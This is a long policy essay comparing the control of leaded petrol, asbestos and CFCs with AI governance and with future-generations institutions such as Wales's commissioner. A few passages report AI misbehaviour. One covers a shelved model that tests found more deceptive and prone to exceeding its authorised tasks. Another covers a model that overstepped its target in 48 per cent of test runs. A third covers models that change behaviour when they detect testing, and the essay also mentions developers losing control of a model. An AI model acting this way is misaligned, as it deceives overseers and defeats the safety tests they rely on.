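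The hardest environmental disputes of the past half-century mostly began when scientists discovered a new way that something already in wide use did harm. The disputes over smog from car exhaust, acid rain and ozone loss all began this way. Parson thinks a newly discovered mechanism of harm predicts delay better than a new technology does. He also expects trouble where the harm depends mainly on how people choose to use a product, as with smartphones, and where one name covers many different activities, as with nanotechnology or artificial intelligence. For example, legislators who tried to ban cloning drew boundaries that researchers easily got around.

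Leaded petrol does not fit this scheme well. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, yet leaded petrol took half a century to control. CFCs took thirteen years, although they did harm by a mechanism nobody had suspected. Parson does say that supporters of regulation often lose the first round or two even when the mechanism is familiar, but a delay of fifty years suggests that his account gives too little weight to who pays for the research and who owns the substitute.

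Where waiting for better knowledge would be too dangerous, Parson recommends more exploratory risk assessment, such as asking how people might want to use a new capability. He would also let governments impose controls earlier, sometimes on the research itself, provided that regulators could later tighten or loosen them. This would require legislators to give technical bodies more authority. He acknowledges that these changes would raise problems of democratic legitimacy and break with the presumption that innovators may proceed unless someone shows a compelling reason to stop them.

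### The case against acting early

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, defends that presumption. He and others who share his view think that controlling a technology too early is usually the greater error, because rules designed to prevent imagined harms also prevent unforeseen benefits. The people who would have benefited never find out, so an official who blocks a useful product rarely hears complaints, while one who approves a dangerous product may lose her job.

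Their main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s the US government left online business largely unregulated, and most of the world's biggest internet companies developed there, while Europe had stricter privacy rules and produced few. This suggests that light regulation helped, but America also had more venture capital and a single huge market with one language, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from regulation. Counting successful companies also measures only the benefits of light regulation, not the harms.

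The four cases give this argument some support. Asbestos did save lives. Gee and Greenberg cite a 1919 estimate that theatre fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and a claim that asbestos could have saved 95 per cent of them. A complete ban in 1898 might well have led to more deaths before good substitutes arrived. However, responding to Deane's report didn't require a ban. Ventilation and a proper survey of workers' health would have been cheap, and theatres could have kept their fire curtains. The argument against early control applies much more strongly to bans than to measures like these.

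Predictions of lost progress were also common in the disputes over lead, and they were often wrong. Emery Hayhurst, a health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, privately told the Public Health Service in 1925 that he shared a critic's concerns but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". In 1973 the industry claimed in an advertisement that removing lead would use an extra million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. But these claims were about the benefits of an existing product, so they can't refute a claim about benefits that nobody has yet discovered.

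A more serious difficulty for those who favour early action is that *Late lessons from early warnings* mostly studied hazards that turned out to be real, so it cannot show how often early warnings are false. Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, of which ten are correct. Ignoring a correct warning costs £50 million, while heeding any warning costs £4 million and prevents the harm if there is one. Heeding them all costs £400 million and ignoring them all costs £500 million, so heeding them is cheaper. If heeding a warning costs £6 million instead, the total rises to £600 million and ignoring them is cheaper. Histories of disasters help to estimate the £50 million but are little help with the other figures. The European Environment Agency itself accepts that too much precaution can lead to lost innovation and lost lines of research.

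The recombinant DNA case is useful here because the warning was apparently a false alarm, or at least exaggerated. The restraint did little harm, largely because it was temporary. The general pause lasted about seven months, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

### When the lessons would carry over

A government can act on an early warning about a new technology, as it could have with leaded petrol, if scientists already understand how the technology causes harm. It also needs researchers who are independent of the industry and have access to the evidence. Factory inspectors could see asbestos dust, and Patterson could measure lead in Greenland ice without Ethyl's permission. If only the manufacturer can examine the product, early warnings will be rarer and easier to dismiss.

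The success with CFCs depended on more unusual circumstances. A small number of large companies made the chemicals, the leading ones could expect to profit from replacements, and many customers could switch and still keep their refrigerators cold. *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, also from Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the Montreal Protocol is no model for problems that lack its crucial features, and that climate change lacks them. Scientists have understood the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, so knowledge alone isn't enough.

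Restraint like the pause before Asilomar requires that only a few people can use the technology and that they have more to lose from their colleagues' disapproval than from a delay. Restraint becomes much harder once they have products to sell or the equipment becomes cheap. When Parson was writing, hobbyists could already buy gene-editing kits for about $200.

The harm must also develop slowly enough for a response to work. Thirteen years was quick for an international treaty, and it was enough because the ozone layer could recover. Parson warns more generally that regulation can safely lag and catch up only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly. In its 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency judged that since 2001 the world had become faster at adopting technologies and slower at acting on complex problems.

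## Does AI make the dilemma worse?

AI makes the information problem worse, because developers do not design a general-purpose model's abilities one by one and nobody can list its uses in advance. Its effect on the power problem varies. A company can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own computers, which nobody could do with the asbestos in people's walls. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and companies have committed so much money to AI that giving it up altogether would be very expensive.

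### Why a model's abilities are hard to foresee

A developer builds a general-purpose model in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers, so the model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of pretraining rather than design it from scratch. Pretraining is a simple process, but it is hard to interpret.

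Developers measure pretraining by its loss. If p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for n tokens, then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If that probability rises to one in two, the loss falls to 0.69. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody can tell from a loss of 0.69 whether the model can find a security flaw in a bank's software. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody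 on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Even someone who knew a model's abilities would have trouble foreseeing its uses. A model that can summarise 400 objections to a planning application for a parish council can also write 400 objections overnight, each in a different voice. A scientist in 1922 knew what to study about leaded petrol because it had one purpose and reached people mainly through exhaust fumes, but an official assessing a general-purpose model has no short list of uses and risks to examine.

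### How quickly abilities have grown

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Some of the problems can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 6 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored about 98 per cent, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*.

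These scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in June 2026 and removed another seven, so the old version might have marked correct answers wrong on 19 problems. This accounts for only a little of the rise. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the exact score at launch as 6.25 per cent, which is three of the 48 private problems. Even if all three were sound, the model solved only about a tenth of the sound problems. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remain.

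Forecasters have often expected slower progress. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders at one point gave a 4 per cent chance that a model would score 90 per cent or more by the end of 2026. In a late 2025 survey, the median AI expert expected the best model to score 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although this meant solving only five of the 15 problems.

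In spring 2026, the same institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers from experts, experienced forecasters and the public ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. But forecasters don't always guess too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that forecasters had been about right on benchmarks in 2025.

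The pretraining figures also show a sudden acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

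This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which Mowshowitz credits with most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. Broader indices of ability do not show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but finds no acceleration on one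 of its four measures.

The speed of AI development is part of the pacing problem, but it also makes the information problem worse, because evidence about AI goes out of date. Suppose researchers spend two years following children who use an AI tutor. By the time they publish, the company has replaced the model several times and can reply that the faults they found were in a product it no longer sells. Kehoe's critics didn't face this difficulty, because the lead in petrol was the same metal in 1965 as in 1925.

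International bodies have trouble keeping up with such changes. In September 2024, governments agreed at the United Nations to set up a scientific panel on AI. Chesterman notes that the panel first met in July 2026. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 between those dates, and two months after the panel's first meeting, a model had solved nearly all of it.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

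This resembles the dilemma of control, but rules become entrenched as well as the technology, a problem Collingridge emphasised less. Companies hire staff to comply with a rule, consultants sell advice on it, and officials build careers on enforcing it, so a bad rule can survive long after people notice its flaws.

The Safety Report does not settle how fast AI will develop. The law firm Wiggin quotes it as saying that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. Tests are also becoming harder to trust. Asbestos had the same properties whether or not it was being inspected, but according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AI models can alter their behaviour depending on the context in which they are running, which complicates safety testing.

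Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should demand. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should rest on scientific understanding of AI's risks and of what reduces them. They want governments to help produce that evidence rather than simply wait for it, by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers who probe models for faults. An earlier proposal from many of the same researchers stressed marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Without that comparison, a government may restrict a model for giving out information that people can already find in a library.

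*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Evidence appears first for harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also decide what to disclose about their own models, and they fund or employ many of the people who study those models. The paper notes that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding better evidence. It recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registering powerful models, commissioning independent risk assessments, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

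The two groups therefore recommend many of the same measures and disagree mainly about what governments should do before the evidence arrives. The history of leaded petrol supports an important point made by Casper and his co-authors, that a government asking for evidence may only be delaying action if it doesn't give independent researchers the access and money to collect it. The 1925 committee asked for further study, and the companies that sold the additive then did the research for forty years.

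How much proof a government should require before acting depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose schools adopt an AI tutor, and some teachers suspect that it makes children worse at reading long books. A one-year study would settle the question. Limiting the tutor's use during that year would cost £2 million, while unlimited use would do £6 million of damage if the teachers are right. The government should limit the tutor's use during the study if the probability that they are right is above one in three, because the expected damage from waiting would then exceed £2 million.

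Now suppose that schools with the tutor also dismiss their reading assistants, and that rehiring them a year later would cost £12 million. If the teachers are right, waiting would then cost £18 million, so the government should act if p is above one in nine. But if an unnecessary limit would stay in force for ten years because nobody repeals it, acting costs £2 million when the teachers are right and £20 million when they are wrong. The threshold then rises to five in nine. A government can reasonably act on weak evidence when the technology is much harder to reverse than the rule, but should want much stronger evidence when the rule is harder to reverse.

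### How AI is becoming entrenched

More than a billion people now use AI, but that alone is weak evidence of entrenchment, because a person can switch chatbots in a minute. Entrenchment is deeper when organisations reorganise around a tool and can no longer work without it. Recruitment may be an example. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with at most a year's experience make up about 7 per cent of new hires at 15 leading technology companies, compared with 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023. The median expert in its survey expects the share to stay close to 7 per cent until 2040. Some forecasters blamed AI and others the wider economy. Whatever the cause, a company that trains few beginners now will have few experienced staff to fall back on in ten years.

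Investment in AI is harder to redirect than its users. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

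Data centres fit most of Collingridge's indicators of inflexibility. They are large, capital-intensive and need special infrastructure. A "hyperscale" centre has a capacity of at least 100 megawatts, enough to supply about 100,000 households. The world had 36 gigawatts of such capacity in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

But these investments entrench AI in general more than they entrench any particular model. A data centre can switch to a safer model, and its owner has little financial reason to object, but the owner would object strongly to a rule that left the building idle. The cost of control therefore depends on what a government wants to change. Correcting a model's behaviour may be cheap, whereas cutting a country's total use of AI would leave companies paying for idle data centres. Chesterman adds that AI companies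 have made large parts of the economy dependent on their success, so a government that wanted such a cut would also have to worry about pensions and share prices.

AI also enters public services in ways that are hard to reverse. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues that continuous deployment in critical infrastructure makes the dilemma worse, because people may recognise a harm only after much of it has occurred. Its examples include opaque credit scores and automated decisions on welfare and healthcare, which the people affected often cannot challenge. It also describes a successful intervention in 2020, when a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights.

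Competition makes AI harder to control as well. Grey and Segerie (2025) explain in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that race dynamics push companies to release systems before testing them adequately. A company that delays for safety gives its rivals time to catch up, and may doubt that they would delay too. Some companies are looking for a way to ease this pressure. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they help competitors, and proposed that developers adopt common limits, which each would exceed only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that limits based on loss alone would have drawbacks.

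Rivalry between states has a similar effect, since each government fears that strict rules will drive developers abroad. Government policy can also change faster than companies can plan. Chesterman describes how the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who has them can run it. The next administration declined to enforce the restrictions and moved to rescind them, though it kept controls on advanced chips.

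Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Researchers can examine these open-weight models without the developer's permission, which helps with the information problem. But open weights make the power problem almost impossible to solve. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after publication, it can remove the file from its website but not from other people's computers. Users may already have modified some of those copies and passed them on. *The Moral Check* points out that takedowns in general cannot recover versions of a model that nobody is monitoring. For an open-weight model, E may come on the day of publication.

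### Models that somebody did withdraw

Most people use the leading models through a website or an app, while the models run on computers that their developers control or rent. A developer can therefore withdraw a model hosted this way from everyone at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The models returned on 1 July.

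This is strong evidence against the hard version of the dilemma. A government used an existing law to take two of the world's most capable AI systems off the market, and then allowed them back. By contrast, Britain took 101 years to ban asbestos, which will stay in its buildings for decades more. But the episode lasted less than three weeks and customers could switch to rival models, so it provides little evidence about whether a government could keep every model with a certain ability off the market for years. Few other governments could have done the same, because the company was American. Withdrawing a model also can't undo what people have already done with it.

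Developers can also shelve a model before anyone outside the company has used it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

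OpenAI had apparently just solved that last problem. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the company built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This correction looks very fast by Collingridge's standards, since the company noticed an error, found a way to measure it and fixed it in the next major model. Yet GPT-6.1 reportedly had similar trouble. A repair to one model may not carry over to the next, so developers have to keep checking for faults they thought they had fixed.

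The decision to shelve the model was also easier than it looks, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and so had a replacement within weeks. A company with nothing else to sell would have found the decision much harder. The evidence also came from tests that OpenAI ran on its own model. If it had ignored the results, outsiders might not have known about them.

### Slow adoption and the length of the window

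Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI's abilities are the wrong thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate progress in AI methods from developing useful products, adopting them, and the wider changes that follow when organisations restructure around them. They think methods can improve quickly while the later stages take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

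Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners did not gain much from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers around many small motors, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and similar organisations have good reason to be cautious. They cite a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in practice. They also distrust user counts. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

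If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have longer to act than the mathematics scores suggest. They therefore recommend building resilience, the ability of societies to absorb and recover from harm, and oppose drastic restrictions based on speculation about future models.

Slow adoption doesn't always lengthen the window for action, however, because it can delay the evidence of harm as well as entrenchment. Suppose there would be enough evidence about an AI product to act on after two years, and the product would be too entrenched to change after three. If adoption takes twice as long and both times double, the evidence arrives after four years and entrenchment after six. The window grows from one year to two, so a regulator that needs 18 months can act in time. But if entrenchment comes after two years and the evidence after three, the same slowdown makes the evidence two years late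 instead of one. Slow adoption helps most when people use the extra time to learn about effects before they become widespread.

Data from 2026 suggest that adoption can be very fast where people don't need to rebuild anything. In April, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI, and by August 25 per cent did, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In 6 per cent, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of this rise may reflect greater honesty rather than greater use. Mathematicians also work mostly with text and can check their results, so the data don't refute the claim that hospitals will be slow. But they do show that in some occupations a new ability now comes into common use within a few months.

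AI companies' revenue is another sign of adoption, because customers seldom keep paying for products they do not use. The AI Futures Project found that forecasters who were about right on benchmark scores in 2025 underestimated how quickly this revenue would grow, the opposite of what one might expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Robots are a better example of slow adoption. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, studies AI that acts through physical machines. A company must buy the machines, get them certified as safe, fit them into a building and redesign the work around them. Most robots that rely on general AI models are still in research or early commercial use. But Liu warns that once the machines are in place, a software update can give all of them a new ability, so slow adoption could end suddenly.

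Liu also doubts that governments would notice AI adoption as it happens. In one of his examples, mobile robots take over transport inside a warehouse while workers continue picking and packing. Official statistics show that the workers still have jobs, but generally not that their work has become faster, more closely controlled, or takes up fewer hours. A government relying on those statistics might miss these changes and wrongly conclude that AI was spreading slowly.

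### Which clock matters for which harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to harms that grow as more people use AI, but it is much less reassuring about harms that need only one capable model and one person who wants to misuse it. Grey and Segerie point out that one motivated person with AI's help might do what once required a team of experts, such as making a biological weapon. An attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals to redesign their procedures, and neither does a developer that uses AI to build better AI. This is why Kaplan thinks developers must not let models improve themselves without human oversight.

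There are therefore two clocks. The adoption clock measures how much people and organisations use and depend on AI. The capability clock measures what the best available model can do, however many people use it.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Clock | What can still be put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment software rejects good applicants unfairly | Many employers adopt it | Adoption | Employers can replace it and reconsider applicants |
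| Too few people learn a profession | Employers stop training beginners | Adoption | Training new people takes years |
| A criminal uses a hosted model to attack a hospital's computers | One model becomes capable enough | Capability | The developer can block access; the hospital must repair its systems |
| A criminal does the same with an open-weight model | Someone publishes a capable enough model | Capability | The hospital can repair its systems, but nobody can withdraw the model |
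| A developer loses control of a powerful model | One developer builds it | Capability | Perhaps nothing |

When harms spread only as fast as people adopt AI, governments can often learn from experience. They can watch the first employers to use recruitment software, compare the applicants it rejects with those it accepts, and require changes before other employers adopt it. The main danger is that nobody collects the evidence, or that the damage appears slowly, as when a profession stops training beginners. A body that needs two or three years to investigate may still be useful for such harms, particularly where the change is likely to last a generation.

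The pace at which AI capabilities advance leaves much less room for learning from harm. Grey and Segerie distinguish between catastrophes that affect a large share of humanity but allow eventual recovery and existential catastrophes, which permanently prevent it. They argue that governments have to prevent the first existential catastrophe because they will not have a chance to learn from it. Governments must then rely on other evidence, such as a test that reveals a dangerous ability or a smaller accident of the same kind.

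Governments sometimes act on such evidence. Chesterman observes that cybersecurity concerns after the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model helped change American policy in mid-2026, and that the Trump administration then provided for voluntary government examination of leading models before release. A demonstration of the model's abilities had some of the effect that, in earlier cases, came only after factory workers fell sick or a hole appeared in the ozone layer.

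How long such a warning remains useful depends partly on how developers release their models. If a hosted model shows a dangerous ability in March, its developer can restrict access while hospitals and banks repair their systems. If another company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability in September, the hospitals and banks will have had six months to prepare, and a government that wants to prevent the publication will have had to decide by August.

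## How long do future-generations institutions take to act?

Most future-generations institutions publish their main report or review once every four or five years, usually on a date that depends on an election. A technology that appears just after one report may not be covered for years. Some institutions have also had powers they could use at any time, such as opening an investigation or asking a parliament to hold back a bill. Using these powers can be much faster, but the Welsh commissioners have used theirs only twice, and Israel and Hungary closed the offices that could delay decisions.

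### The Welsh timetable

Wales has a detailed timetable, most of it written into the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*. The Act lists seven goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and public bodies must set objectives that contribute to them. The *Cymru Can* briefing from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, written for the government that took office in 2026, describes the goals as the future that Wales is aiming for by 2050.

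The steps towards 2050 follow elections to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Ministers must publish their objectives within six months of an election, and a Future Trends Report, which predicts social, economic, environmental and cultural changes, within twelve. The commissioner has until a year before the next election to publish a Future Generations Report on what public bodies should do better. The first came out in May 2020. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) marked the Act's tenth anniversary, and the next report is due in 2029. New ministers have to take the latest report into account when they set their objectives, so it can influence a government formed after the commissioner wrote it.

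These dates give a rough value for R, the time an institution needs to respond. Suppose a new kind of AI tutor reached Welsh schools in May 2025, just too late for that year's report. The next report would appear in May 2029, the election would follow in May 2030, and ministers would have until November 2030, 66 months after the tutor arrived, to set objectives that dealt with it. If the tutor arrived just in time for the 2029 report, the process would take 18 months. The average is 42 months if new technologies are equally likely to appear at any point in the cycle.

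Ministers can revise their objectives at any time. They and other public bodies must also review their objectives every year when they report on their progress. The Act therefore lets a government respond quickly to a new technology, but the commissioner's main report prompts it to do so only once a term.

Public bodies and governments also take time to reply to a report. By the summer of 2026, 50 public bodies, or 89 per cent of those the Act covers, had answered the 2025 recommendations. The commissioner's office counts 22 per cent of the recommendations as adopted and another 30 per cent as accepted. The previous Welsh government had also replied, but it left office after the May 2026 election, so the commissioner planned to ask its successor for an updated answer by 1 November 2026, eighteen months after the report came out.

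Some results came sooner. All 13 public services boards, which bring together the council, health board and other services in an area, are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with about half before the report. These figures come from the office whose influence they measure, and some boards might have started anyway. Still, the figures suggest that public bodies can act on a clear recommendation within about a year of receiving it.

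### Finland, the United Nations and the European Union

Finland's timetable also follows its parliamentary terms. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page, the government sends parliament a report on long-term prospects at least once a term, and the 17-member committee's main task is to prepare parliament's response. The Parliament of Finland (2018) described the purpose as recognising important themes while the alternatives are "still completely open to deliberation". In other words, the committee tries to raise an issue well before E, the moment when acting becomes too costly.

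The committee doesn't depend on the four-year cycle, which is poorly suited to catching issues early. Apart from the government's report, it chooses its own topics, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of European bodies that advise parliaments on technology. It could therefore commission a study of a new AI system within weeks if its modest research budget allowed. However, it does not deliberate on bills or review the annual budget, so a quick study leads to quick action only if other politicians take it up.

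The United Nations is working to a similar interval. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) and promised to review its implementation at the General Assembly's eighty-third session, in 2028. The United Nations' *Paragraph 32(c)*, a page that tracks the preparations, lists internal consultations in the second quarter of 2026, about two years before the review, on the structure of the Secretary-General's report.

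The declaration also took note of a plan for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, who could have spoken up between reviews. According to Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, a senior UN official said weeks after the summit that the Secretary-General would appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN has since put the appointment on hold because of its finances and a wider reform, and nearly two years after the declaration it still had no envoy. Tilbury, who was once Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations, thinks less visible work may matter as much, such as a planned network of staff responsible for future generations across UN agencies.

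The European Union moved faster. The European Commission published its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) on 5 March 2026, less than eighteen months after the UN declaration. It promises an index of fairness between generations, guidance to help officials think about the future, and continued checks on how its main proposals affect young people. It will publish a progress report in early 2028, in time for the UN review.

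The strategy may have come quickly partly because it commits the Commission to little. Euronews (2025) reported that the work would have no dedicated budget. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, complained that the strategy relied on dialogue and sharing good practice rather than enforceable measures. Much of the strategy also concerns people already alive, such as young people who cannot afford a home.

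| Body | Scheduled work | Interval | Latest or next deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh ministers | Well-being objectives | Within 6 months of each election | November 2026 |
| Welsh ministers | Future Trends Report | Within 12 months of each election | May 2027 |
| Welsh ministers | Report on national indicators | 1 year | Every October |
| Welsh commissioner | Future Generations Report | 5 years until 2025, then 4 | 2029 |
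| Welsh public services boards | Local assessment and plan | 5 years | Plans likely to be reviewed in 2027 |
| Finland's government and committee | Report on the future, and parliament's response | At least once in a 4-year term | Once in the current term |
| Israel's commission | Opinions on bills | Followed parliament's business | Abolished in 2007 |
| Hungary's commissioner | Investigations | Case by case | Separate office ended in 2011 |
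| United Nations | Review of the declaration | 4 years | 2028 |
| European Commission | Progress report on its strategy | About 2 years | Early 2028 |

### What ten years of the Welsh Act have shown

Meeting these deadlines does not guarantee that anything changes. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found that Welsh public bodies were planning and reporting adequately, but had put the Act into practice too slowly and with mixed results. Derek Walker, who has been commissioner since 2023 and includes AI in his strategy, told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve its seven goals. Others thought it was too early to judge. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said everyone had known from the start that the Act would take time, and pointed to a 20-year programme of cultural change.

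Some of the delay comes from the timetable. Each public services board must assess its area and write a new plan every five years, and the Vale of Glamorgan Council said that preparing these documents took nearly half the cycle. Denbighshire's council objected that the assessments were likely to be repetitive because so little changed in five years. Five years may well be too short for measuring change in poverty or public health in a Welsh county, but it is very long for AI, which changes within months.

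The deadlines also clash. Natural Resources Wales, the country's environmental agency, said that the boards' plans and the area statements required by a separate environmental law were meant to complement each other, but that their cycles did not match and staff had sometimes duplicated work. Public bodies also choose how long their own objectives last, which may be less than five years or more than ten. Walker said nobody could assess progress towards those objectives without a common framework.

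Senedd terms have shrunk from five years to four, which will cut the commissioner's guaranteed time to prepare the Future Generations Report by one-third, from 36 months to 24. Ministers can take twelve months to publish their Future Trends Report, and the commissioner must finish a year before the next election, so up to 24 months of a term are unavailable, whatever its length. Ministers could restore some of the lost time by publishing early.

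Hutt told the committee that changing the Act's timescales would require legislation. For the commissioner's report, regulations would be enough without a new Act, because *Part 3 The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* lets ministers use them to change the reporting period. The committee asked the next government to identify clashing deadlines across several laws by June 2027, and then to bring in a short bill that would let ministers adjust them.

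The committee also called for a "rapid review" of the whole Act, with draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in force before the 2030 election. In March 2021, an earlier Senedd committee had suggested that the Senedd examine the Act early in its next term. The later committee began gathering evidence in May 2025, near the end of that term, and found that one of the main problems from 2021, a confusing set of partnerships between public bodies, was largely unchanged. The Welsh government then declined to decide on its own evaluation until after the 2026 election. If the timetable holds, the reforms may take effect nine years after the 2021 suggestion.

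### Why the cycles are long

People would learn little from frequent reports on many of the things these institutions monitor. Suppose healthy life expectancy in a county is rising by 0.1 years annually, and the survey that measures it cannot reliably detect a change smaller than half a year. Officials would need five years of data to see the improvement, and an annual report would mostly reflect random variation. Walker made a related point about the national indicators, which ministers choose to measure progress. He thought some could be better but opposed changing them continually, because nobody could then measure progress against a fixed standard.

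Lawmakers tie the reports' publication dates to elections because they want governments to use the reports. A commissioner who publishes a year before an election gives every party time to respond. Hutt thought that shorter Senedd terms might strengthen the commissioner's office by adding urgency, though she accepted that they could strain its resources. But elections also interrupt work already under way, as happened when the commissioner had to ask a second government to respond to the same report.

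Consultation also takes time. Before publishing a Future Generations Report, the Welsh commissioner must consult all 56 public bodies the Act now covers, along with voluntary organisations, businesses, trade unions, representatives of residents in each council area and an advisory panel. The commissioner can't ask people not yet born what they want, but has more authority to speak for them after listening to a wide range of living people. Consultation also helps the commissioner find problems that don't appear in public statistics. But it would be hard to repeat the whole process every time a company released a new AI model.

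Small budgets make all of this slower. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the commissioner's office received £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. A larger staff could consult and write at the same time, or prepare a short report on an urgent subject without abandoning the long one, but more money would not make the life-expectancy data available any sooner.

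### Powers that do not wait for a report

Section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* lets the Welsh commissioner review, at any time, whether a public body is protecting the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The body must hand over the information the commissioner asks for, unless another law forbids it. The commissioner then publishes a report. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow any recommendations in it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses an alternative, and must publish its response.

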